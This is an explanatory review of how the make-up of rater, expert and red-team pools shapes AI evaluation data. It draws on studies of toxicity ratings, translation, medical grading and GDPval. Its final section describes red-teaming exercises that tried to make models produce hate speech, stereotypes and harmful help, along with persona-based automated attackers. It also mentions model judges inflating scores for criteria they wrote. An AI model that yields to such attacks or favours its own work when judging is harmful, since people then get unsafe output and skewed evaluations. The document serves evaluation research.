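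Some of the differences between studies may come from what raters were judging. Gender affected toxicity ratings when the replies were about gender, and race affected offensiveness ratings when the posts were anti-Black. Munir and colleagues cite similar evidence that raters are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. Subject matter can't explain everything, since the largest racial differences in the study by Ali and colleagues were in ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness.

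### Why group labels predict individuals poorly

Demographics often predict individual ratings poorly. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Orlikowski and others, who modelled gender, age, education and sexual orientation separately and found that none predicted disagreement about hate speech well. Biester and others found no significant gender differences across several labelling tasks. In another hate speech study, race was an important predictor, but so were people's use of social media and whether they considered toxic content a problem.

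However, Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite Pei and Jurgens (2023), who show that raters' demographic characteristics influence their judgements of offensiveness. Both findings can be true. Suppose two groups of five raters score the same reply for harm on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Ratings | Average | Raters who give 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Group B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3 of 5 |

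Group B's average is one point higher, but the ratings overlap heavily. Statisticians measure variation by adding up the squared distances from an average. The total for all ten ratings is 22.5 when measured from the overall average of 3.5, and 20 when each rating is measured from its own group's average. The difference between the groups therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 22.5, or 11%, and the other 89% lies within the groups.

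When a rater's group is unknown, the best guess of their score is 3.5, with an average error of 1.3 points. Knowing the group changes the best guess to 3 or 4 but reduces the average error only to 1.2 points. Of the 25 possible pairs with one rater from each group, Group A's rater gives the higher score in six.

But if a developer labels a reply "harmful" when most raters give it at least 4, Group A's ratings would label this reply acceptable and Group B's would label it harmful, even though group membership explains only 11% of the variation. Hiring 1,000 more similar raters in each group would not remove the disagreement.

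Ratings in the study by Ali and colleagues also varied widely within groups. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.44 among Black raters, 0.35 among White raters, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.38 among both men and women. These values are all low, so a model trained only on conservatives' ratings, for example, would learn from people who often disagreed with one another.

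### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues also tested whether these differences carry over into models. They trained separate copies of seven small open models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on ratings from different groups. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers without first building a reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity or emotional awareness on a scale from 0 to 1.

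The table shows the average differences across the seven models. For comparison, the last two rows show what happened when the researchers kept a broad pool of raters but changed how they recorded or combined the ratings.

| Training data compared | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
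| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point scale minus yes-or-no scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings kept minus majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |

All three group differences were statistically significant, but none was larger than five points on a 100-point scale. Replacing individual ratings with a majority vote made a larger difference than replacing women's ratings with men's. The group effects also did not extend to every measure. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not significantly change emotional awareness.

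This is useful evidence that the choice of raters can affect a model's behaviour, but the direction of the effects is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini scored models trained on White raters' feedback higher for emotional awareness. Black raters might have judged the same answers differently, since they had rated the original replies higher for emotional awareness than White raters had. If GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more like White raters do, the models trained on White raters' feedback would have an advantage.

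The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. But that check can't show whether the judge favours one group, because two experts can't represent the full range of views among Black and White participants. A better test would have members of each group rate the answers from every model. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, which model was better would depend on which group's ratings were used.

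Chance differences between samples may also have contributed. The study had 138 Black participants who rated five replies each, so the comparison between Black and White raters used at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness per group. Because participants received random replies, the two training sets probably contained partly different replies. Training models on two random samples from the same group would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

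Aroyo and colleagues cite two earlier projects with similar findings. In one, raters' first language, age and education affected the performance of models that detect abusive language. In the other, Goyal and others found significant differences among the toxicity ratings of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and people who belonged to neither group, and showed that such differences can affect how models perform.

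Sap and colleagues also checked whose ratings best matched the scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool that scores text for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. Both correlations were weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

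For posts in African American English, Perspective's scores were more closely linked to women's ratings than to men's. They were also more closely linked to the ratings of people who believed in a single correct form of English. Sap and colleagues call this a pilot study. It shows that a finished system can match some people's judgements better than others', but it doesn't show that the people who rated its training data caused the pattern.

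### When a different pool would change a ranking

A developer often uses raters to decide which of two models is better. In that case, a small difference between groups matters only if the contest is close. A model's overall win rate is the average of its win rates in each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the pool:

win rate = share of A × win rate among A + share of B × win rate among B

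Suppose A-raters prefer a new model to an old one in 55% of comparisons, but B-raters prefer it in only 40%. In a pool that is 60% A-raters, the new model wins 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 40 = 49% of comparisons and narrowly loses. If a screening test removes the B-raters, the new model wins 55%. It wins overall whenever A-raters make up more than two thirds of the pool.

If the new model instead won 58% of comparisons among A-raters and 52% among B-raters, no mixture of the two groups would reverse the ranking. A developer can therefore test how much a ranking depends on the mix of raters by reporting results separately for each group. Separate results are more useful than knowing that the groups' average ratings differ, but they require enough raters from each group to tell a real reversal from noise.

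The answers on offer also limit how much difference raters can make. In crowdsourced preference datasets such as PRISM, people can choose only from the answers they see. Ali and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others, who compared 21 language models with about 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied significantly less than the people's. If both answers support the same side of a contested question, raters on the other side cannot express their view by ranking them.

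### OpenAI's survey of public preferences

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the public's preferences with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They all had to be able to read English but could give their explanations in their native language.

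OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. This fits other evidence that raters' views matter much more on some subjects than on others. An average over all subjects can hide this difference.

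The 80% figure is difficult to judge without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already learned from human preference data, and that a different model might interpret the same rules differently. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI used the results to propose changes to the document. In one method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, wrote possible changes, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to participants' choices. In another, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method had missed this preference.

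Choosing changes because they raise agreement has the same weakness as choosing raters for agreement. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals captured what they meant, which it lists as a limitation of the study. Asking a new group whose rankings had not influenced the changes would be a stronger test.

OpenAI's staff also kept the final decision, so public input could change the rules only where the company agreed. They adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't practical. One sensible reason for keeping this control is that a participant who wants a model to write persuasive political messages may be thinking about one user, while OpenAI has to consider the effect of millions of such messages.

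The study focused on preferences that participants shared, so it provides little evidence about how the rules would differ if OpenAI had followed one group instead of another. OpenAI released the data, so other researchers can look for such differences. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment as a way to collect public feedback.

### Contested and factual items

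A developer can often separate facts from values by splitting a question in two. For the medicine replies in the earlier examples, it could ask raters whether a dose is within the normal range and, separately, whether a model should provide it. If raters disagree about the normal range, they need better information, and the developer can check the answer in a medical reference. The make-up of the rater pool matters for the second question, because raters may still disagree about whether the model should provide the dose even when they agree on the range.

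In the safety task that Aroyo and colleagues designed, raters say separately whether a conversation contains demonstrably false or outdated theories and whether it takes sides on a controversial topic. If raters gave only a single "unsafe" label, researchers could not tell whether two groups differed in knowledge or in politics.

Raters' backgrounds can affect their answers even to factual questions. Fleisig and colleagues mention research on image labelling in which people used different regional names for the same object, or disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counted as a "bird". A British rater and an American rater asked to find the biscuits in a photograph might choose different foods and both be correct in their own dialect. A clearer question would remove the problem, whereas balancing the number of British and American raters would only produce a compromise between the two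 meanings.

The experiment on group ratings offers limited evidence on whether the choice of raters affects a model's factual ability. Ali and colleagues tested their trained models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Averaged across the seven models, the gap in scores was about 0.2 percentage points between training on White and Black raters' feedback, 0.1 between liberals' and conservatives', and 0.8 between women's and men's. Individual models showed larger gaps, but in different directions.

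This suggests that the choice of group had no consistent effect on factual ability. But the raters in this training did not rate answers for accuracy, and Ali and colleagues say that MMLU does not test what they trained the models to do. If two groups held different factual beliefs and rated answers to factual questions, models trained on their ratings could well give different answers.

### Quotas and questions about values

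A demographic quota makes sense when a developer wants to describe what a population thinks. If half the future users are women, a 90% male pool is a poor basis for claims about all users, even if gender turns out to have little effect on the ratings. The quota protects against differences that nobody thought to measure. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* recommends recruiting large, broad pools and recording raters' demographics to check that they stay broad.

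The quota has to apply to labels as well as people. Fleisig and colleagues point out that many projects don't limit how much one person can label. Suppose a project hires ten women and ten men, but two of the men supply half of the labels and everyone else shares the rest equally. Men would then supply about 72% of the labels, and most of those would come from those two men.

Quotas also become impractical as the number of characteristics grows. DICES has 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, so ten raters in each required 120 raters. Adding two genders and three political positions would make 72 combinations and require 720 raters. A developer who can't afford that many has to decide which differences are likely to matter for the task.

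Measuring values directly is better when research has already linked a specific attitude to the task. This need not take long, since Sap and colleagues used one question per attitude in their second study. Asking the questions after the rating task, as they did in their first study, avoids suggesting to raters how they should rate. However, the questions can be intrusive, and people may not answer honestly if they think their job depends on their answers. A developer should at least make the questions optional and keep the answers away from anyone who decides on pay or future work.

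Sometimes the right thing to measure is raters' knowledge, rather than their race or values. For posts in African American English, Sap and colleagues suggest including raters who speak the dialect or who understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic. In their data, Black and White raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found such posts. A developer who needs raters familiar with the dialect should test for that familiarity, since a racial quota could fail to identify who has it in either group.

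Developers who know their raters' values also have to decide whose judgments to count, which they can't settle with statistics. A representative pool would include people who score high on racist beliefs and see less racism in anti-Black posts. A developer that wants to measure public opinion has to count their answers. One that wants to protect the people those posts target might give more weight to Black raters or write a prescriptive rule. Sap and colleagues report that some hate speech projects have instead selected crowdworkers for their liberal views. That may suit a project with a stated policy, but the project shouldn't present its labels as what people in general consider hateful.

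## Do expert raters give more valid data?

Experts give more valid data on tasks that need specialist knowledge, because they notice errors that other people miss. But they often disagree, and some questions fall outside their training. For example, a doctor can check whether a reply recommends a safe dose, but may be a poor judge of whether a worried parent would understand the reply.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

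Some language researchers claimed in 2008 that a few crowdworkers could replace one expert. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of methods for evaluating machine-written text, mentions this claim alongside later work in which only experts or trained evaluators could tell human writing from a model's.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, found that professional translators ranked translation systems differently from crowd workers. The researchers compared ten translations of each text from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly competition for translation software. People wrote two of the ten Chinese-to-English translations and three of the ten English-to-German translations.

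The researchers ran three evaluations for each language pair. Crowd workers gave each segment one score from 0 to 6. Six professional translators used the same scale, with three of them scoring each segment. Six other professionals marked individual errors, also with three people per segment. In this evaluation, a major error added five points, most minor errors added one, and a badly garbled segment scored 25, so lower scores were better. The table shows some of the Chinese-to-English results, with ranks in brackets.

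| Translation | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (software) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (software) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| Online-B (software) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

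Crowd workers and professionals used the same 0–6 scale, so comparing their scores mostly shows the effect of who did the rating. The crowd ranked one human translation below several machine translations, while the professionals ranked both human translations clearly above the machine ones. The professionals gave three scores per segment and the crowd only one, but extra scores mainly reduce random noise and would not normally turn a 0.05-point gap between Human A and VolcTrans into a 0.31-point gap.

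The scheme had much less effect on the rankings. For Chinese to English, the professionals who marked errors ranked the systems in the same order as those who gave scores, apart from one tie. For English to German, only two neighbouring systems changed places. The two methods agreed less on individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5.

Freitag and colleagues argue that marking errors separates similar systems better than the simple scale does. Two of the Chinese-to-English systems, from Tencent and DiDi, differed by 0.04 points on the simple scale and 0.29 in error points. But the error scores were more spread out. As a share of the range between the best and worst translations, the gap was 9% on the simple scale and 12% in error points, so the advantage looks small here. No crowd workers used the error scheme, so we can't tell from the study whether detailed instructions would have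 made up for their lack of training.

The crowd did better on English to German. Its ranking was close to the professionals', except that it placed one human translation fifth instead of third. Linguists had deliberately paraphrased this translation, and crowd workers seem to prefer more literal ones. The paraphrased translation came last of ten in WMT's official results, even though the raters for that language pair were researchers and translators. WMT's raters had scored different documents for different systems, so it is hard to say why they ranked it so low.

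Using professional translators to show that professional translations are best is somewhat circular, because the raters and the translators may share the norms of their profession. The error marks partly address this, since anyone who reads both languages can check whether a highlighted phrase is wrong. The professionals also didn't always agree with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives agreement scores of about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese among those who marked errors.

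### English teachers and machine-written stories

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) found a similar difference with stories. Three English teachers and several groups of Mechanical Turk workers rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The workers came from English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks.

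Workers gave GPT-2's stories an average of 3.44 out of 5 for relevance to the writing prompt. Three other groups gave the human stories between 3.46 and 3.71, so these ratings barely separated the two kinds of writing. The teachers gave GPT-2's stories 2.54 and the human stories 3.82.

When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, their average relevance scores became 3.49 for the human stories and 2.70 for the GPT-2 stories. The researchers got this gap, about 60% as large as the teachers', by changing the task without hiring experts.

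Practice may also explain part of the teachers' advantage. Each teacher rated all 400 stories and needed about 10 to 20 of them to settle on a standard, whereas most workers rated only one or two. Even so, Karpinska and colleagues recommend using experts where possible. The teachers cost $187.50 per 200 stories, and the workers cost $144.

Agreement on the human-written stories would not have shown whether the teachers or the workers were better raters. Krippendorff's alpha for one group of workers was 0.21 for grammar, 0.14 for coherence and 0.27 for relevance, and for the teachers it was 0.19, 0.14 and 0.25. The teachers agreed with each other much more than the workers did only on the relevance of GPT-2's stories (0.54 against 0.10).

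### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on health conversations. It drew on 262 physicians, who wrote criteria for each conversation, such as whether a reply advises someone to seek emergency care. A model judge decides which criteria each reply meets. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians make some of the same decisions.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. About 77% of their labels were "met", so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is low for people with similar professional training.

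Stricter admission rules would probably not have helped much. Differences in physicians' overall leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Grading within their own specialty made no detectable difference, although the researchers had to guess specialties from the cases each physician graded.

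Better questions might help more. Other physicians had marked which conversations lacked necessary information or were unclear. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases from those conversations, compared with 13.4% where there was genuine medical uncertainty and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Adding the missing details could raise agreement without selecting physicians who think alike. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so much of the disagreement would probably remain.

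Low agreement also occurs outside HealthBench. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites ER-Reason, an emergency medicine test in which physicians gave exactly the same score for the final diagnosis 52.6% of the time.

Newer tests match the experts and cases more closely to a particular setting. HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) uses in its evaluation, has 525 cases built around questions from clinicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026) covers Chinese clinical practice with 2,500 cases, each with 30 physician-curated criteria. A physician who knows one country's guidelines well may not know another's.

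### The highest score a model judge can reach

Researchers often treat the rate at which experts agree with each other as the highest score a model judge could achieve. The true limit can be higher. Suppose that, on a given case, each physician independently has a chance *q* of choosing the answer most physicians would choose. The chance that two of them agree is

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

Most HealthBench cases had exactly two graders, who agreed about 77.5% of the time. If every case is equally hard, this means that each physician gives the answer most physicians would give about 87% of the time. A judge that always chose that answer would therefore match an individual physician more often than physicians match each other.

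But the disagreement might be concentrated in hard cases. If physicians always agreed on 55% of cases and were evenly split on the other 45%, they would also agree 77.5% of the time overall. No judge could match them more often than that, because any answer to an evenly split case would match only half of them. A judge's highest possible score lies between 77.5% and 87%, depending on how the disagreement is distributed.

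A judge that matches physicians 77.5% of the time could therefore be as good as possible, or it could be choosing the less popular answer on about 13% of cases. It is hard to tell which from HealthBench's data, because 94% of cases had only two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a breast biopsy study in which pathologists who re-examined slides with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, a more consistent judge could do better than any one of them.

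GPT-4.1, the model judge, scored 0.709 on macro F1, which averages its performance on "met" and "not met" labels. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas think disagreement among physicians limits how high a judge can score, and that GPT-4.1's score mainly reflects this limit. They may be right, but matching the physicians' level of agreement doesn't show that the judge has reached the limit. A judge that had reached it would still repeat any mistake that most physicians made.

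Experts may also be more useful for writing criteria than for applying them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27% on one benchmark. It also describes a test in which models gave inflated scores when they had written the criteria.

### Experienced professionals and GDPval

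*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test based on real tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting legal documents and planning factory layouts. The experts who created the tasks needed at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and a record of recognition, promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of those who applied to write tasks and had at least five qualified professionals per occupation.

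These rules favour people who have succeeded in established organisations. That makes sense for testing whether a model's work would satisfy an experienced manager, but it may exclude skilled people who never wanted to be managers. OpenAI's researchers also shaped the expert pool by judging which task writers were good enough to become reviewers.

For 220 of the tasks, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and Patwardhan and colleagues calculated agreement between two experts as

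agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between the experts averaged 71%. Two people tossing coins would score 50%, so the experts were about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers say kappa and alpha are less suitable because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered scores. Reporting one of them would have made the result easier to compare with other studies.

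OpenAI's automated grader matched the experts 66% of the time. A judge that always chose the answer closest to the experts' views would match an individual expert at least as often as experts match each other, so this grader could still improve. It was based on GPT-5 and did worse when grading OpenAI's own strongest models. Experts also agreed with each other less about stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. As models improve, developers will probably need more expert judgements to rank them reliably.

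### Errors in expert answers

Experts' own answers can also be wrong. In WMT's Chinese-to-English evaluation, crowd workers judged each machine translation by comparing it with a human translation. The professionals in the study by Freitag and colleagues found about one major error for every two segments in the two human translations they checked. One of these, Human A, was presumably the reference the crowd workers had used, since WMT had not scored it.

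A software translation could therefore lose points for correctly translating a phrase that the reference got wrong. Human B came last of the nine translations that WMT scored, but the professionals later ranked it above all the software. The professionals who found the errors also varied in strictness, with some up to about 30% stricter or more lenient than average.

Each GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, but the experts who graded the work still rated about 8% of the tasks as underspecified. GDPval does avoid the risk of treating a professional's work as the only correct answer. It uses that work as a comparison, so a model's work can be rated better.

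Discussion can correct some mistakes. Two of the English teachers met to re-rate 60 of the stories on which they had disagreed most. In about 20% of cases, one of them rejected their own earlier rating as a lapse. After discussing the remaining differences, they reached a consensus on 80% of the stories. Some of the remaining disagreements reflected differences in how strict the teachers were, which more expertise would not necessarily change.

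### When credentials don't match the question

In one disagreement over slang, one teacher marked a story down for breaking the rules of formal grammar, while the other thought the language suited the prompt. A teaching certificate is weak evidence that someone can judge whether young readers would find the dialogue natural. The teachers also agreed no better than chance about how enjoyable the stories were.

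Munir and colleagues cite research in which men overlooked street-safety risks that women experience, and they describe AI systems that misinterpret young people's online slang. An expert in road design might judge the street lighting correctly and still not know which routes women avoid at night.

Experts may also misjudge what other people understand, because they find it hard to ignore their own knowledge. Suppose ten physicians approve a reply telling parents how often to give a child a medicine. The developer then asks 50 parents when they would give the next dose, and 15 get it wrong. The physicians were right about the medicine, but the reply is unsafe for many parents.

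Ordinary users can miss things that experts notice. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to people who had vented or asked for advice on Reddit. A version of GPT-5.6 wrote the replies with no assigned role, as a friend, or as a therapist. Replies written as a friend were more likely to endorse the poster's interpretation of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame.

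In the United States, 94 adults read some of the replies and rated the friend and therapist versions as about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). Two raters with clinical training from a university counselling programme checked 60 of the replies and both identified the same 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of lay raters noticed only 18 of these. A developer that relied on helpfulness ratings could easily miss this behaviour.

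The evidence for this finding is limited. The two trained raters had a weighted kappa of only 0.40 on endorsement (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Endorsing someone's view can also be the right response if another person has treated them badly. The lay raters were judging replies to strangers, not seeking help themselves, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether any reply made someone feel better or worse.

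Two model judges agreed with the trained raters' average on endorsement more than the raters agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65. Averaging removes some of each person's inconsistency, so a judge can match the average better than one person matches another. Chi and colleagues rightly warn against treating this as evidence that the models were better than the raters.

### Which claims need experts

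A developer can choose raters more sensibly by deciding what it wants to claim about the model.

| Claim about a reply | Who should judge it |
|---|---|
| The dose is correct | Pharmacists or physicians, with a check against a medical reference |
| The translation preserves the meaning | Professional translators |
| Patients understand the instructions | Patients, by explaining what they would do |
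| The joke is enjoyable | The intended readers |
| The legal letter is accurate and usable | Lawyers for accuracy, clients for usability |
| The emotional support is helpful | People seeking support, with trained counsellors checking for risks |

When a claim needs judgements from both experts and users, the developer should report them separately. If 90% of pharmacists approve a set of instructions but only 40% of patients understand them, an average of 65% misrepresents both results. The developer could ask pharmacists to remove incorrect instructions and then test the rest with patients.

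This works less well for emotional support, where experts and users may want different things from the same reply. A counsellor might worry that a comforting message reinforces someone's anger, while the person who received it feels understood. Following people over time would give better evidence about who was right than asking either group to rate more messages.

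## Does the choice of red-teamers and instructions change what a red team finds?

The instructions strongly affect what a red team looks for, and in simulations they also change how often its attacks succeed. There is less evidence on the choice of red-teamers. Individual red-teamers differ in skill, but a large study that assigned attacks by race and gender found that this had no significant effect on attackers' success. However, raters from the group under attack counted more failures than other raters.

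### Who can notice a flaw

Suppose a model has a flaw that only one potential red-teamer in five has the background to notice, and each of those people finds it half the time. Ten people without that background will never find it. If a developer draws ten people at random, each has a 10% chance of finding it, so the team has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance. A team chosen to include two people with the right background has a 1 − 0.5^2, or 75%, chance.

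A random team of ten also has two such people on average, but the number varies. About 11% of random teams have none, and they always miss the flaw. Some teams have four, but this raises the chance of finding the flaw only from 75% to 94%, which doesn't make up for the teams with too few. The developer would need about 13 random recruits to do as well as the planned team.

The recruitment pool also affects what a red team finds. If only one person in 50 had the right background, ten random recruits would find the flaw about 10% of the time.

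Well-chosen red-teamers can still miss a flaw if their instructions direct them elsewhere. If the instructions cut each person's chance of finding it from 50% to 25%, the planned team's chance would fall from 75% to 44%.

### Anthropic's crowd in 2022

Red-teamers can contribute unevenly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 people in the United States, most of them on Mechanical Turk, were paid to try to make models behave badly. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so the data mostly reflect their ideas. They made about 620 attacks each, compared with about 28 each for everyone else.

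The researchers also estimated how effective each red-teamer was and found that some were much better than others. They did not report what share of the successful attacks came from the best red-teamers. They scored success with a model trained on the red-teamers' own choices of which of two replies was more harmful. If the most prolific people also made most of those choices, the scores may partly reflect what those people considered harmful.

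When Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for prolific and unusually effective red-teamers, their main comparisons between models did not change significantly. Uneven contributions may therefore be a bigger problem for finding every kind of flaw than for deciding which model is safer.

The study can't show whether red-teamers' backgrounds explained their differences in skill. Only 115 people answered a demographic survey, and the data were anonymous, so the researchers could not link the answers to particular attacks. Some Mechanical Turk workers reused a template and changed a few words, which produced many attacks but tested little that was new. Pay may explain some of this repetition, since these workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations.

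Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attacks that tried to get harmful code from the models, even though the models had learned partly from computer code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. Ganguli and colleagues think a crowd with more domain experts might have attempted attacks involving code, but that the same crowd might have done so too if the instructions had mentioned code. They had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity.

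Raters often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, and the researchers compared their ratings with the attackers' own. Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

### Matching people to the group under attack

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, tested more directly whether it matters who attacks and who judges. In it, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. Some red-teamers had to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race, gender or combination of the two. The researchers gave half of these attacks to members of the targeted group, who they thought would know the stereotypes better, and half to other people.

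They also varied who judged the conversations. In the table, the *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

| Result | Members of the targeted group | Other people | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker got the model to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacker got the model to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Rater judged that the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
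| Rater judged that the model broke the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Neither difference between attackers is statistically significant, and the two differences point in opposite directions. A useful effect is still possible, because a six-point gap with a *p*-value of 0.10 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +13 points.

Two groups of attackers might also each succeed in 26% of their attacks but expose different weaknesses, in which case a developer would learn more by hiring from both. The instructions told attackers which rule to break and which group to target, so their backgrounds could influence the results less than in an open-ended exercise.

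The effect on raters is clearer, although its size is uncertain. For the two rules together, group members saw a violation in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for other raters, but its table gives 39%. The table's separate figures for hate speech and stereotypes, both 41%, fit the smaller gap much better. Only 17% of the conversations were rated by both groups, so some of the gap could come from differences between conversations.

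The two groups of raters seemed to notice different things. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Other raters more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more likely to mention a refusal or disclaimer as a reason for not reporting a failure. If the hate speech gap held when both groups rated the same 1,000 conversations, one group would report 500 failures and the other 410.

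Recruitment limited what the study could cover. All the participants lived in the United States and attacked the model only in English. The researchers also recruited too few non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, so they could not test attacks on those groups as thoroughly as planned.

### Who does red-teaming

Recent interview studies suggest that red-teamers' training and workplaces affect which risks they look for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate collections of attacks for testing models. The interviewees' disciplines influenced whether they treated red-teaming as open exploration or as a classification task.

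Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook who would use a model, in what setting, and how they would interact with it. Developers and researchers can reuse red-teaming datasets, so a gap left by one small team may reappear in many later tests.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work, such as managing products or moderating content. The interviewees' average age was 26, two were women, and more than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience. The researchers found that some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after a product's release. They attribute such problems partly to organisational factors, including resistance and inertia, so hiring different people might not be enough to solve them.

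Neither sample can show what red-teamers are like in general. Both are small, and Ren and colleagues found some participants through introductions from earlier ones, which tends to bring in similar people. The studies also didn't compare their participants' results with those of differently composed teams.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue for teams that include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the subject being tested. They cite earlier work suggesting that most red-teamers employed by companies know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. Their position paper has no new data, so it provides no independent evidence that mixed teams find more problems.

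Developers can also try to imitate a varied team by giving simulated attackers different personas. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng (2026) found that such attackers succeeded more often than an existing automated method, while their prompts remained varied. In a separate study, 11 industry practitioners used a tool based on the idea, and its suggestions encouraged them to think unconventionally even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. But a persona is a kind of instruction. A model told to write as a nurse has no nursing experience, so the simulated attackers' success is better evidence for varying the instructions than for varying the people.

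### Where the instructions send people

Weidinger and colleagues used software to give each red-teamer an assignment that combined a rule to break, a style of use, a level of aggression and, for some rules, a group to target. Red-teamers chose their own topic. The researchers compared the resulting conversations with Anthropic's 2022 attacks, those from the 2023 public contest at DEF CON, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They grouped nearly 15,000 conversations into 20 subjects. The table shows the share of each collection in four of these subjects.

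| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | *STAR* | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |

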